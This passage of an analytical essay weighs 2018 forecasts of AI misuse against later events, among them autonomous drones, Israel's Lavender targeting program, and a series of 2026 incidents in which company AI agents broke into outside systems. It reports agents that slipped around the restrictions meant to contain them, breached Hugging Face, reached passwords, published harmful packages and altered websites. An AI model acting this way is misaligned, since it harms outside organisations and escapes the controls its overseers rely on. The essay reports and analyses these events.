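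AI tools have also become targets of attacks, another of the 2018 predictions. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* (2026) describes malicious software that spread in May and June 2026, partly through files associated with AI coding assistants. The first wave affected more than 170 software packages, which people had downloaded over 518 million times in total. Most of those downloads may have been harmless, so the total is a poor guide to how many computers were affected.

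None of the AI-run attacks described here has so far done nearly as much damage as NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017 that didn't use AI. American officials put NotPetya's worldwide cost at about $10 billion.

### Weapons

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They wrote that such weapons would be feasible within "years, not decades", and that if any major power pressed ahead with developing them, cheap ones would eventually become as common as Kalashnikovs.

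They were right that autonomous weapons were feasible. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone in 2020 that could attack without a connection to its operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack. The evidence from Ukraine is firmer. Both sides have used drones that follow a target on their own for the last stretch of the flight, once a pilot has chosen it, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

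It is hard to tell whether AI has already been a main cause of thousands of deaths. Drones have killed many people in Ukraine, but people chose most of the targets, and nobody publishes a separate count of deaths caused by drones with automatic guidance. AI's role in Gaza is more disputed. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts made independent checks.

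If the officers' account is right, a machine's errors contributed to many deaths. But commanders decided how much checking to require and how many civilian deaths to accept, and they might have bombed as heavily with a list that people had compiled. This case is the strongest candidate for a large problem under the threshold used here, though it remains unproven that AI was a main cause. It also falls outside the letter's definition, because a person approved each strike.

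The letter warned that terrorists would obtain cheap autonomous weapons, which has not happened on any documented scale. Brundage and colleagues shared this fear and imagined a cleaning robot carrying a bomb into a ministry. Armed groups were already using drones in 2018 and have kept using them, but with human pilots. Brundage and colleagues were more accurate in predicting that opposition from powerful countries would prevent a strong ban on autonomous weapons.

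### Agents in other people's systems

Brundage and colleagues left accidents out of their report. In 2026, the AI companies' own agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, caused a series of accidents.

In July about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told them to do this, but they were trying to succeed at their assigned tasks. OpenAI later attributed the incident to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the systems pursued a goal in ways their makers had not intended. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) adds that Google, Meta and Anthropic have acknowledged similar incidents. Those three companies traced theirs to tests mistakenly left connected to the internet, while OpenAI's agents had worked around restrictions meant to contain them.

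The damage was real but limited:

- At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 machines in live use and reached private files and passwords, which the company then had to replace.
- A Meta model changed the internal systems of a company that Meta has not named.
- A harmful software package published by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before its removal, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems. In September Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case of Anthropic's models entering outside systems.
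- Agents of several unnamed companies read confidential business records in India.
- OpenAI's agents also altered some public websites, which others had to clean up. By late September the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, describes an agent that tried to break into a government website during a routine data-retrieval task. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, observed unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%).

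None of these accounts includes a death or large financial losses, so the incidents do not amount to a large problem. They are evidence about a possible future problem, because they resemble on a small scale what Karnofsky described in 2016, a system that meets its stated goal by means nobody wanted. Sceptics such as Etzioni had answered that an intelligent program acts only when asked, but these programs, while carrying out tasks they had been given, did things nobody had asked them to do.

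OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended cybersecurity tests by outside groups and, for several weeks, its riskier kinds of training. These pauses were voluntary and came after something had gone wrong, but they show that companies under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes stop, which many people in 2016 would have doubted.

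### Why counts of incidents mislead

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts prepared for some thirty governments, found that harm from AI-generated content was well documented, but that there was little systematic data on how common or severe it was. It also judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control. The report came out in February, before the summer's break-ins. The break-ins do not overturn its judgement about loss of control, since people could still shut the agents down, but they make that judgement less reassuring.

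Incident counts are an unreliable measure of how large these problems became. The AI Incident Database, which collects mostly news reports, listed 149 incidents for 2023 and 233 for 2024, a rise of 56%. But if journalists report one incident in ten in the first year and one in five in the second, the count doubles even if the number of incidents stays the same. The incidents also differ enormously in size, and different collectors get different totals. *Wired*'s list for the 2024 elections had 78 cases, while the German Marshall Fund's had 133, partly because the Fund's list started earlier.

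For example, on 20 September Cross knew of five agent incidents at three companies. Within days, OpenAI's own notices covered more than 100 organisations, though that figure counts organisations that may have been affected rather than incidents. Most of the difference comes from a company searching its old records, not from many new attacks that week. Undercounting is just as likely. None of the affected Indian organisations had noticed the intrusions, so the official number would have been zero without the companies' voluntary disclosures.

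### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Except with sexual imagery and perhaps war, society has so far coped better than many people feared. Websites removed political fakes, banks and companies learned to check unusual payment requests, and AI companies watched for abuse and closed accounts. A sceptic can argue that people usually adapt to new technology this way, and that the forecasters underestimated their ability to do so.

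People may have adapted partly because of the forecasts. Meneses, in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), argued that the many warnings after 2018 had kept malicious deepfakes out of the election by prompting social networks to act, legislators to pass laws and voters to become more suspicious while the technology was still hard to get. If so, the warnings worked, and the lack of malicious deepfakes in that election should not count against the forecast.

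This may be partly true, but the evidence from later elections favours Kapoor and Narayanan's simpler explanation. By 2024 the technology was easy to get, which removed one of Meneses' four protections, yet deepfakes still did not become widespread in elections. In Bangladesh, fakes made without AI were more than twenty times as common as deepfakes, although the warnings and new laws had been mostly American and European. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019 partly because it feared mass disinformation, but that did not follow when Meta's much stronger LLaMA became openly available in 2023. Even the $6 million fine for the fake Biden call relied on rules about automated calls that had existed for years.

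Sexual deepfakes are a hard case for both sides. People knew about the problem from the start, but for years the warnings led to little more than bans on particular websites. Society did not adapt in time by itself, as sceptics would have expected it to, and the warnings did not make it adapt either. The tools were profitable, and the victims had little political influence until they included ministers and members of parliament.

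The warnings did some good with AI agents, but late. Researchers had written for years about systems that pursue a goal in unintended ways, so OpenAI had a name for what had happened and probably stopped training more quickly as a result. But the company conceded that signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in could have led it to act sooner, much as Yudkowsky had predicted that warning signs would appear without a clear signal to act. Adaptation also does little to explain why the break-ins did so little damage. Many organisations learned of them only when an AI company wrote to them, so their own defences can't have limited the harm. The agents were trying to do well at assigned tasks and had little reason to destroy anything once inside.
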